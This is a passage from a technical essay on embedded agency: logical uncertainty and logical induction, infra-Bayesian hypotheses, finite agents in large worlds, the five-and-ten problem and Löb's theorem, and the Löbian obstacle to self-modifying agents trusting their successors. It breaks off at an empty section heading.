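A reflective oracle gives its agents unlimited computing power, so they are never unsure what their own hypotheses predict, whereas real agents often are. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program it runs might still be unsure of its output. The input might depend on a coin toss that the person didn't see, or the program might calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is odd, which the person hasn't worked out. Looking at the coin would resolve the first uncertainty, but the person could resolve the second just by thinking for longer, without any new observation.

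Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A classical Bayesian can't be logically uncertain. Let $\phi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. If $\phi$ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies $\phi$, and the laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. The Bayesian therefore has to be as sure of $\phi$ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If $\phi$ is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation. So a probability of 10% violates the laws of probability whether $\phi$ is true or false, even though most people would consider it sensible before doing the calculation.

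### Why a Bayesian has to know what its hypotheses imply

This idealisation, logical omniscience, also matters for learning about the physical world. Suppose a machine prints "odd" or "even", and an agent thinks it equally likely that the machine chooses by tossing a fair coin or that it prints whether the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is odd or even. The machine prints "odd". If the digit is odd, the probability of the digit hypothesis should rise to 2/3, and if the digit is even, it should fall to zero. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit can't tell which update to make.

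If the agent assumes for now that the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, the observation changes nothing. When the agent later works out the digit, it has to give the old observation its proper weight, but Bayes's rule has no step for this because it covers only updates on new observations.

Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Clark Glymour raised it in 1980 with an example from physics. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that general relativity implies exactly this extra shift. Physicists took the discovery of this logical consequence as strong support for the theory, although nobody had made a new observation.

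An agent must also be logically omniscient to avoid a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. If an agent prices a \$1 bet on $\phi$ at 10 cents, someone who has already calculated the digit can buy or sell the bet at a guaranteed profit. The bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that the usual ban on Dutch books is therefore implausibly strong.

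### What more time can and cannot fix

An agent with enough time can calculate any digit of $\pi$, so uncertainty about its digits comes from limited computation alone. But no finite amount of time is enough for all of mathematics. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) defines the goal as assigning coherent probabilities to the sentences of a theory. Probabilities are coherent if every theorem has probability 1 and, whenever the theory proves that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their probabilities. No program can calculate coherent probabilities for a theory as rich as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

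MIRI derives this from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Suppose a program could calculate such probabilities to any accuracy. Another program could then go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of the accepted sentences above zero. If the sentences accepted so far have a joint probability of 0.4, at least one of the two choices for the next sentence must leave a joint probability of at least 0.2. The program can find a choice that leaves at least 0.1 by calculating both probabilities to within 0.05.

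Continuing in this way would produce a complete list of answers that never contradicts the axioms or itself. Gödel's theorem implies that no program can produce such a list. The proof doesn't depend on a time or memory limit, so the result applies to any agent that is a program, even one that can run for a billion years before each decision.

| Task | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Find the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ | Enough time |
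| Confirm that a provable sentence is provable | Enough time, but no program can calculate in advance how much |
| Assign coherent probabilities to all sentences | A halting oracle |
| Be certain of every truth of arithmetic | More than any finite number of levels of halting oracles |

The most demanding task comes from the philosophy of science. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) start from two conditions that Hilary Putnam set for a theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough for science, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. In Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1, even if no one can prove it. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. If one could, "has probability 1" would define truth for arithmetic,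 which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

Gaifman and Snir proposed requiring definable probabilities only for simple empirical sentences, such as "the third toss is heads", because these probabilities determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the benefit of a rich language. They prefer to weaken the framework so that it requires probability 1 only for provable sentences. The probabilities are then definable in arithmetic, but still no program can calculate them.

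An agent could instead begin with computable probabilities that aren't coherent, and correct them as it proves theorems. MIRI warns that its beliefs may swing wildly forever. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to an unsettled claim $\phi$ and, independently, to each of many theorems it hasn't proved yet. For any such theorem $\psi$, "$\phi$ implies $\psi$" is also a theorem. When the agent proves this implication, it rules out the case where $\phi$ is true and $\psi$ is false, and the probability of $\phi$ falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

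Each further proof of this kind, with a new $\psi$, halves the odds on $\phi$ again, so ten reduce them to 1 in 1,024. Proofs that "not $\phi$" implies $\psi$ double the odds instead. Someone who chooses the order of the proofs can therefore move the agent's belief up and down as often as they like, using only true theorems that have no real bearing on $\phi$.

### Logical induction

An agent can approach coherence over time, but this is a weak requirement by itself. Suppose a program `prg` hasn't finished running. An agent might give probability 1 to both "`prg` outputs 0" and "`prg` outputs 1", and correct itself only when the program finishes. Its beliefs would be coherent in the limit but useless while the program was running. A good reasoner should notice much earlier that the two claims exclude each other.

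Garrabrant and colleagues get such a reasoner by weakening the ban on Dutch books enough that a program can obey it. They treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day, a theorem-prover adds to a list of proven sentences, and the agent publishes new prices.

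The traders in this market are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell. They must run in polynomial time, so the number of steps a trader takes on day $n$ can't grow faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. Their orders must also change continuously with the prices.

A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's shares on a given day under every way of labelling sentences true or false that the proofs so far haven't ruled out.

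This condition implies, among other things, that every price converges. If the price of a sentence fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The trader would never risk more than the price of one share. Garrabrant and colleagues prove in a similar way that the prices are coherent in the limit.

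Their construction of a logical inductor has two parts. The first is a trading firm that combines all the polynomial-time traders. It lists them and gives each one a range of budgets, and the $k$-th trader with a budget of $b$ dollars has weight $2^{-k-b}$. The firm's total possible loss is then at most

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

dollars, and if any single trader could exploit the market, so could the firm. This resembles a Bayesian mixture, with traders in place of hypotheses.

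The second part is a market maker, which sees how the firm will respond to any prices before it sets them. If only one sentence is for sale, it looks for a price where the firm neither buys nor sells. If the firm wants to buy at every price, the market maker charges \$1, and the firm can't gain by buying. With many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, and the market maker searches for prices close enough to these to keep the firm's total gains small. The traders' orders have to vary continuously with prices because a trader who buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above would trade at every price, just as some road builders contradict every forecast.

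### What a logical inductor learns

The most useful guarantees concern patterns. If a polynomial-time program can generate one theorem for each day, a logical inductor's price for the theorem of day $n$ approaches \$1 as $n$ grows, even if the theorem-prover won't reach it until much later. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying shares in these theorems for less than \$1 and waiting for the proofs.

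Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's dealings with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. After Hardy verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust the next one before proving it. If no trader can find a pattern in the digits of $\pi$, the inductor's price for "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

A logical inductor can't solve the halting problem, but it learns to recognise families of programs that halt. It also learns not to expect non-halting programs to halt within any computable time limit. Its limiting prices do at least as well as the universal prior behind AIXI, up to a constant factor. So an ordinary program can approach the forecasts of this uncomputable prior, although only in the limit.

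The inductor can even handle sentences about its own prices, such as one that is true exactly when the inductor prices it below 80 cents today. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is: "At ten tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." Becoming confident that the claim is true would make it false, and becoming confident that it is false would make it true. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the inductor's prices converge to 80 cents.

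The sentence still has a definite truth value on any given day, so its price is wrong by at least about 20 cents. But the price is so close to the threshold that traders can't profit from knowing which side it is on, because their orders change continuously with prices. A reflective oracle avoids contradiction by randomising its answers, but a logical inductor doesn't need to, because traders can see its prices only with limited precision.

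### How long does a logical inductor take?

Logical induction replaces AIXI's uncomputable calculation with a program, but doesn't describe a bounded agent. Its traders have a time limit, but its market maker has no comparable limit. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the algorithm's running time isn't well specified, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and possible prices. They prove that the inductor assigns a theorem high probability by day $n$, but calculating one day's prices might take longer than proving the theorem.

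"Logical Induction" also proves that no program can calculate how long one must wait for good prices. Suppose a program could name, for each sentence, a day after which the price will be above 99 cents if the sentence is provable, and likewise for every other price below \$1. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence has no proof, its price eventually stays below \$1 by some fixed margin, because a logical inductor's prices converge to \$1 only for provable sentences. The price would therefore eventually be below one of the thresholds after the day named for it, which would show that no proof exists. But no program can decide provability in general, so no program can name these days for every sentence.

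Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It doesn't select which questions to work on, and they don't know whether it makes good use of old evidence. They designed it for reasoners with limited powers of deduction, but it leaves open how a reasoner with a fixed number of steps should use those steps.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

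A bounded agent may also lack the memory or time to describe its whole environment, even if it could work out every consequence of its beliefs. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, allows hypotheses that describe only part of an environment.

In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives the example of a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a simple pattern and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent has considered. A Bayesian agent must still assign probabilities to the odd bits, and bad guesses about them can prevent it from learning the pattern in the even ones.

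Suppose 60% of the even bits are ones, and a third of the odd bits are. A Bayesian considers two hypotheses:

| | Ones among even bits | Ones among odd bits |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 33% |
| Hypothesis A | 60% | 90% |
| Hypothesis B | 50% | 50% |

Hypothesis A is exactly right about the even bits, but it is so wrong about the odd bits that the odds in favour of B typically more than double with each pair of bits. The agent therefore becomes almost certain that the even bits are tosses of a fair coin.

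An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. For example, one hypothesis might contain every distribution in which 60% of the even-numbered bits are ones, with no restriction on the odd-numbered bits. The agent judges each plan by its expected reward under the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan that scores highest.

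For example, suppose an agent may bet \$1 at even odds on any bit, or decline. The agent's hypothesis is that each even bit is a one with probability 90%, with no constraint on the odd bits. Betting that an even bit is a one has an expected gain of 80 cents. In the worst case, any definite bet on an odd bit loses, so the agent declines those bets. If the true environment fits this hypothesis, the agent can expect to gain at least 80 cents for every two bits.

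This guarantee replaces realizability with a weaker condition. The agent's hypotheses must include a set of environments that contains the true one, but not necessarily the true environment itself. One set can cover uncountably many environments, including some that the agent could never describe individually, so the condition also suits agents that can store only a few short hypotheses.

However, the guarantee is only as strong as the worst environment in the set allows. A set that contains every possible environment is sure to contain the true one, but it usually guarantees almost nothing. If the odd bits were all ones, the agent in the example would miss a sure \$1 on each of them until it adopted a more specific hypothesis.

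Filan asked why the agent shouldn't average over the distributions in the set. Kosoy replied that any such average is an ordinary prior, which has guarantees only for environments that match it. For example, treating the odd bits as fair coin tosses doesn't help if a third of them are ones. She acknowledged that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already found an equivalent rule for updating such beliefs. She and Appel added, among other things, a connection to reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), including limits on how much reward an agent loses while learning.

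Kosoy thinks infra-Bayesianism also handles logical uncertainty to some extent, and more fully if the agent has a computer to experiment with. But the basic theory doesn't limit the agent's computing time, and the worst case in a large set can be hard to compute.

Kosoy and Appel developed a further version, infra-Bayesian physicalism, for a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. AIXI's hypotheses describe what the agent will see, not what the universe is like. Suppose someone throws a towel over its camera. The hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black is only slightly more complicated than the usual laws, so AIXI gives it significant probability. A physicist would consider a law that mentions one particular camera absurdly contrived. In Kosoy and Appel's version, hypotheses describe the universe from outside, and the agent searches each hypothetical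 universe for places where its own program is running. The agent should expect to observe the inputs that the program receives at those places.

### A finite agent in an infinite world

The big world hypothesis in reinforcement learning is that the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent can't store a complete solution and should never stop adjusting an approximate one. Researchers usually model this by giving the agent an explicit limit on memory or computing power. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the fact that the agent is part of the world.

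Their worlds, which they call universal-local environments, have three main features. A state assigns a symbol to each of countably many cells, all but finitely many of which are blank. The world can simulate any program. Every cell changes by the same rule, which depends on a finite neighbourhood around the cell.

John Conway's Game of Life, for example, is an endless grid of black and white squares. Each square's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a square's colour two steps ahead therefore requires the current colours of that square and the 24 around it.

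An agent in such a world is an automaton that occupies a finite group of cells. Some cells hold its inputs, some its outputs and some its internal state. One function determines the outputs from the inputs and internal state, and another updates the internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if everything that can influence the internal cells over a given number of steps passes through the input cells, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learner that sees only part of its environment. Under this condition, the agent has the clear input and output channels that Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy lacks, even though it is part of the world.

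Every such agent also provably has a limited capacity, because the definition allows an agent to occupy only finitely many cells. An agent with 10 internal cells of two colours, for example, has only 1,024 internal states. This result doesn't show that being part of a world makes an agent finite, since the definition excludes infinite parts of an infinite world, such as all the even-numbered cells in an endless row.

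Two other limits depend more directly on the agent being inside its world, and an agent outside it would have neither. An automaton can't be arbitrarily small, so it can't observe or change arbitrarily small details of its world. The world may also need several steps to simulate one step of the agent, in which case the agent thinks more slowly than its surroundings change.

### Is it always better to keep learning?

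To show that agents should keep learning, Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal called interactivity. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and $K(x \mid y)$ the length of the shortest program that does so when given $y$. An agent's interactivity is

$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

An agent that always does the same thing scores low because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores low because its past doesn't help to predict its future. But an agent that has produced 1,000 random bits and then repeats them scores about 1,000.

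According to the paper's main theorem, the highest interactivity an agent can reach rises with its capacity and exceeds it by at most a constant. The proof of this upper limit assumes that the agent generates its own behaviour, but the definition counts observations as part of behaviour. Suppose a world shows the same random string of 1,000 bits over and over to an agent that can store one bit and does nothing. The agent's future behaviour takes about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch and almost none given its past, so its interactivity is about 1,000, and a longer string would raise it further. The limit therefore appears to hold only for agents that generate their own experience.

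No program can calculate $K$ in general, so the practical version of interactivity uses the agent's prediction errors. It compares the errors the agent would make if its predictor stopped learning now with the errors it makes while the predictor keeps learning. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent whose goal is to maximize interactivity does worse if it stops learning. That is nearly true by definition, because once the predictor stops learning, the two sets of errors are the same and the score is zero. An agent with another goal, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, may lose nothing by stopping.

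The experiments test learning algorithms in a simple setting where the agent observes only its own actions. A neural network chooses the actions, and a linear predictor forecasts them. The network does well if its actions are hard to forecast for a predictor that has stopped learning but easy for one that is still learning. Networks with ReLUs, a common nonlinear component, could not sustain this, and their actions lost all predictable structure. Purely linear networks could, by producing actions that formed gradually changing waves. Making these networks wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a lot.

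Work from 2026 still uses both ways of modelling a limited agent. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* argues from the big world hypothesis that an agent must stay in continual contact with a world that exceeds any finite description. *Artificial Agency Program* sets explicit limits, with separate budgets for what an embedded agent can observe, do and compute. It also rewards the agent for improving its predictions, which resembles interactivity.

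### Does "embedded" mean "bounded"?

The commenter who had noticed a gap between ideal rules and the strategies they search, a blogger known as nostalgebraist, thought that it undermined the whole search for an ideal theory of embedded agents. Let $S$ be the set of strategies that some kind of agent can carry out, and $R$ the ideal rule that searches $S$ but usually lies outside it:

| Theory | Strategies in $S$ | What $R$ requires |
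|---|---|---|
| AIXI's method of prediction | All computable predictors | More than any program can do |
| Logical induction | All polynomial-time traders | More than polynomial time |
| Classical Bayesian reasoning | Those that use a limited set of hypotheses | Every logical combination of the hypotheses |
| AIXI with a reflective oracle | All strategies for machines with the oracle | A machine with the same oracle |

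Building a real agent means choosing one member of $S$. Even if averaging several models and preferring simple ones are good practices, a program that does both is already one of the programs AIXI considers, so AIXI's formula describes only the extra benefit of doing these things on a scale that no program can achieve.

For the same reason, nostalgebraist rejected the idea that good practical agents approximate the ideal. A strong chess player may choose the same moves as someone who consults every possible player and weights their advice by past results, but the strong player isn't consulting anyone.

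Another participant replied that chess programs do approximate an ideal. They search a few moves ahead and estimate who is winning, which is a shortened version of searching the whole game. The participant argued that the more general a problem is, the more its solution has to resemble brute-force search. nostalgebraist answered that many different procedures have the same ideal as their limit, so approximating that ideal doesn't explain why one works well.

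Infinite series for $\pi$ illustrate this. Ten terms of $4 - \tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{4}{5} - \cdots$ give about 3.04, while ten terms of $3 + \tfrac{4}{2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4} - \tfrac{4}{4 \cdot 5 \cdot 6} + \cdots$ give about 3.1418. Both series converge to $\pi$, so the difference in accuracy after ten terms comes from the choice of series.

A defender of general theories used computer vision to give a better reason for starting from an ideal. Working out how a depth camera has moved is very hard in general. It becomes easy if one assumes that the whole scene has shifted or turned together, and when the program fails, that assumption is the natural thing to check. An ideal can therefore help engineers keep track of their simplifications, even if it doesn't determine which ones they should make.

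The last row of the table was the most direct challenge to nostalgebraist's argument. A reader pointed out that AIXI agents with a reflective oracle belong to their own class and reach equilibrium with one another, so there is no need to look for a more powerful rule. The reader agreed that these agents have little to do with our world, but thought they differ from real agents only in their resources and are just as embedded.

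nostalgebraist had thought of this work as being only about game theory, and accepted that it was relevant. The remaining disagreement was about the word "embedded". MIRI's chapter states that "Embedded agents are non-Bayesian" and need resource-limited updates. Both statements are false of AIXI with a reflective oracle, unless "embedded" already implies limited resources.

nostalgebraist concluded that "a theory of rationality for embedded agents" could mean either of two things. It might be a theory about agents as powerful as the theory's own ideal, or one that also applies to agents with arbitrarily little power. The theory of AIXI with a reflective oracle explains why that agent is well designed, but not whether a particular robot is.

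Much of the confusion about what the embedded-agency argument assumes comes from two meanings of "embedded". If it means only that an agent is part of the world it models, unlimited computing power and a suitable oracle can put the agent back in its own hypothesis class. If it also means that the agent's computation is bounded, an oracle doesn't help, and the agent can't search all of $S$. AIXI-tl, the version of AIXI limited to programs of a set length and running time, needs roughly $2^{100}$ times a million steps per decision to run every 100-bit program for a million steps. The agent therefore takes vastly more steps than any of the programs it considers.

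### The case for unbounded analysis

Some researchers nevertheless think the best way to understand a problem is to first solve it for an agent with unlimited computing power. They call this approach unbounded analysis, and their main example is Claude Shannon's description of perfect chess.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and correctly argued that it must contain a hidden person. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas a chess position allows many moves. Shannon's search through all possible moves answered this objection, even though no computer could carry out the search.

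Poe lacked the basic idea of a search, so a faster machine wouldn't have helped him. According to the argument, if nobody can say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody understands what kind of work the solution involves. The program must also be complete, lacking only a large enough computer to run it. A chess program that relies on an unexplained measure of how good each move is doesn't meet this requirement. Neither does a theory of embedded agents that adds an unexplained term for the effects of the agent's actions on its own hardware.

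Demski and Garrabrant follow this tradition when they compare themselves to a theorist, who doesn't mind that nobody could run the model. But MIRI's chapter immediately adds that the features that make a model impossible to run can also make it too different from the thing it is supposed to explain. We can learn from AIXI about agents that roughly follow Bayes's rule with roughly adequate hypotheses, but embedded agents also face problems that are "different in kind".

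Limited computation adds logical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the digits of $\pi$, which disappears when computing power is unlimited. Shannon's search also doesn't show how to choose a good move after looking at only a small share of the possible positions, which a real chess program has to do. But the contrarian road builders can defeat a mapmaker however much computing power the mapmaker has, so a theorist can study them without limiting computation.

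In a later discussion on the same forum, one participant liked the idea that embedded agency is about boundedness but doubted that researchers should start from idealised rationality and try to "drag it down to Earth". The participant thought that if AIXI isn't worth studying, AIXI-tl probably isn't either. Another participant defended idealisation by pointing to probability theory, which began with games of chance and is now useful in statistics and everyday decisions.

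The same participant agreed that AIXI-tl was the wrong way to make AIXI more realistic, because AIXI-tl only forces an uncomputable method into a computable form. Logical induction seemed a better model, since making it computable required solving new problems. Logical induction is still an unbounded solution, but the problem it solves exists only for reasoners who can't work out everything their beliefs imply.

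## Do the problems of choice and self-trust shrink with more computation?

An agent inside its world has to choose as well as predict. In Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. An agent that reasons about itself by logical proof may take the five, even though the world is so simple that neither limited memory nor missing hypotheses can explain the mistake.

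Let $A$ be the agent's program and $U$ the universe's program. $U$ outputs whatever $A$ outputs, so the agent's utility is the value of the bill it takes. The two programs can refer to each other's text by quining. The agent searches through all proofs of up to $N$ symbols for a statement of the form

$$(A = 5 \Rightarrow U = x) \text{ and } (A = 10 \Rightarrow U = y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are each 0, 5 or 10, and $x$ is greater than $y$. If it finds a proof of such a statement, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten by default.

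This rule can fail even though taking the five leads to 5 and taking the ten leads to 10. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if the agent takes the five, the statement "if the agent takes the ten, the universe outputs 0" is true. Let $P$ be the statement with $x = 5$ and $y = 0$. $P$ is true if the agent takes the five and false if it takes the ten. Finding a proof of $P$ would make the agent take the five, which would make $P$ true.

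### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that every statement with this property is provable. Let $\Box P$ mean that $P$ is provable from the axioms. According to Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then they prove $P$:

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself much as a quine does: "If this sentence is provable, then $P$." So $\psi$ is equivalent to $\Box\psi \rightarrow P$.

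1. Suppose $\psi$ is provable. Then $\Box\psi \rightarrow P$ is provable too. So is $\Box\psi$, because the axioms are strong enough to check a proof. Together these give a proof of $P$. Hence $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box P$.
2. By assumption, $\Box P \rightarrow P$. Combining this with step 1 gives $\Box\psi \rightarrow P$.
3. That is what $\psi$ states, so steps 1 and 2 amount to a proof of $\psi$.
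4. Since $\psi$ has a proof, the axioms prove $\Box\psi$, and by step 2 they prove $P$.

In the five-and-ten problem, we can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ from the axioms by tracing the agent's program. If $P$ has a proof, an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the five. The universe then outputs 5, so the first half of $P$ is true, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take the ten. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable, so the agent finds the proof and takes the five. It makes no logical error, since everything it has proved is true.

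The agent makes the bad choice only when its search is long enough. With a small $N$, it finds no proof and takes the ten dollars by default, but once $N$ is large enough, it finds the proof of $P$ and takes the five instead. An oracle that reveals whether $P$ is provable wouldn't help either, because the ordinary form of Löb's theorem then applies directly and the agent again takes the five.

A different agent might look for any proof of what each action leads to, and take the better action. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because there is a very short proof that taking the five leads to 5 and taking the ten leads to 10. But this depends on the universe being easy to understand. Demski and Garrabrant note that if the universe is replaced with a program that behaves the same way but has more obscure code, this short proof becomes longer while the spurious one hardly changes.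 The agent may then find the spurious proof first.

One reader suggested a weaker logic, such as relevance logic, in which a false statement doesn't imply everything. This might block the inference from "the agent doesn't take the ten" to "if it takes the ten, the universe outputs 0". The agent would still need a rule for identifying the correct consequences of an action it won't take.

### A version for limited proof search

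The problem Löb's theorem raises also arises for agents with limited resources. The original theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real agent can search only up to some limit, and a proof of $P$ longer than that limit has no effect on what the agent does. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that applies to such agents.

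Roughly, the bounded theorem concerns a family of statements $P_N$, one for each limit $N$. Suppose the axioms prove, for every large $N$, that a proof of $P_N$ within the limit would make $P_N$ true. If the limit grows fast enough, the axioms then prove $P_N$ for all large $N$. One general proof covers all these cases, so the proof for a particular $N$ has to add little more than $N$ itself. A billion takes only 10 digits to write, which is negligible for an agent that can read proofs a billion symbols long. The agent with the two bills will therefore find its spurious proof once its limit is high enough.

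The same reasoning can also help agents. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma can read each other's programs, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. By the bounded theorem, when the limits are high enough, there is a short enough proof that both cooperate, so both find it and cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3, compared with 1 in the game's only Nash equilibrium.

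Moshe Tennenholtz and Lance Fortnow had already studied programs that cooperate in this game, but according to Critch, that cooperation depended on testing whether the two programs were equal. A player that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect if the other program contains an extra space. Players that search for proofs can cooperate even if their programs differ, because they need only a proof about what the other will do. So a longer search makes one agent take the smaller bill but lets others reach a better outcome than classical game theory allows.

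### When an agent knows what it will do

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a related problem. It estimates the result $B$ of an action $a$ by the conditional probability

$$P(B \mid a) = \frac{P(a \text{ and } B)}{P(a)}$$

If the agent is certain that it won't take $a$, then $P(a) = 0$ and the formula gives $0/0$. The agent has no estimate of what $a$ would lead to, so it can't compare $a$ with the action it expects to take.

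A classical Besyian that knows its own source code can't avoid this, because it is logically omniscient and so knows which action its code will produce. Demski and Garrabrant add that giving up logical omniscience doesn't eliminate the problem, since a more limited reasoner can also come to know what it will do. More computing power gives such a reasoner more opportunities to find out.

A common suggestion is that an agent can never be certain of its actions, because its hardware might fail. A small amount of uncertainty avoids dividing by zero but can still produce a bad estimate. Suppose a path on the left is worth 5 and a path on the right is worth 10. The agent always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, which happens once in a million times and also causes other harm worth −100. Conditional on going right, the agent expects $10 - 100 = -90$, so it goes left. The estimate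 is correct for the times it goes right, but those are all accidents, and they are rare only because the agent relies on this estimate.

An agent that plays similar games many times could occasionally try each action as an experiment. Demski and Garrabrant explain that this works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to experiment. Otherwise it can treat experiments as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. More computing power can make this method worse. If the agent decides when to experiment by looking at distant digits of $\pi$, a more powerful agent could calculate those digits in advance. A truly random source would prevent this.

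Even unpredictable experiments can mislead an agent. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly, but the interviewer would not hire an agent with a policy of stealing. The experiment shows the effect of stealing unexpectedly, whereas the agent needs to know the effect of being the kind of agent that steals.

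People seem to have no trouble taking the ten dollars. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because it is unclear what "the result of an action I won't take" means, even when the agent knows everything about the world. They don't expect future machines to fail as a result of knowing their own actions.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that can improve itself also has to judge whether its future versions will act well. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building similar agents with the same goals, which then do the same. They called this tiling because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

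They began with agents that rely on proof. In his introduction to the work, Yudkowsky explained that self-modifications shouldn't each carry an independent risk of disaster. With a risk of 0.1% per modification, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 modifications is about 63%. Proofs don't accumulate risk this way, because every proof is reliable if the axioms are true.

Suppose that an agent and its successor both use the proof system $T$, and the successor takes an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe. To approve the successor, the agent wants to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It knows that if the successor takes $b$, then $T$ proves that $b$ is safe. It therefore needs the further step

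$$\Box(b \text{ is safe}) \rightarrow b \text{ is safe}$$

By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this only if it already proves that $b$ is safe. The agent therefore can't trust its successor on the grounds that the successor uses sound methods, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. The agent has to check every action the successor might take, even though it built the successor to make those decisions.

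The agent could instead build a successor with a weaker proof system. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_{10}$ can trust a successor that uses $T_9$, which can trust one that uses $T_8$. After ten generations, the successor uses $T_0$ and can't justify building another like itself. Faster proof search doesn't help, because the step the agent needs has no proof in its own system.

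Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle for agents that reason by logic, but could extend them only very crudely to agents that use probabilities. They also had no good method for bounded agents, which can't find the best possible action. Letting such agents accept any action that is good enough seemed too weak a rule.

One reader asked why this model of a self-modifying AI should be more relevant than a dozen others, such as the Chinese economy or a chess program that adjusts its own strategy. Yudkowsky replied that a first formal model is useful even if it is wrong, because people can then say exactly what it fails to do. He cited AIXI as an example of a model that had made criticism more precise. The reader still thought there might be so many equally plausible models, perhaps $10^{10}$, that work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant.

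### Why the agent can't just simulate its successor

An agent with enough computing power might avoid the need for trust by simulating its successor exactly to see what it will do. But this requires the agent to be larger than the successor, whereas the purpose of self-improvement is to build successors at least as capable as the agent.

Suppose an agent has a million steps for each decision and can simulate only successors that are at least 1% slower than itself. If every successor is exactly 1% slower than the agent before it, the agent after 1,000 generations has about 43 steps per decision. If the first agent had a billion steps, that agent would have about 43,000. More computing power delays the decline but doesn't stop it. Unlimited power doesn't help either when the successor is just as powerful, because two such agents that simulate each other never finish.

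An agent therefore needs to be able to trust a successor without predicting its actions in detail, much as a driver plans a route without planning every turn of the wheel. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, describe the goal as reasoning reliably about future versions of an agent that are far more intelligent than the current one.

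### Trust without proof

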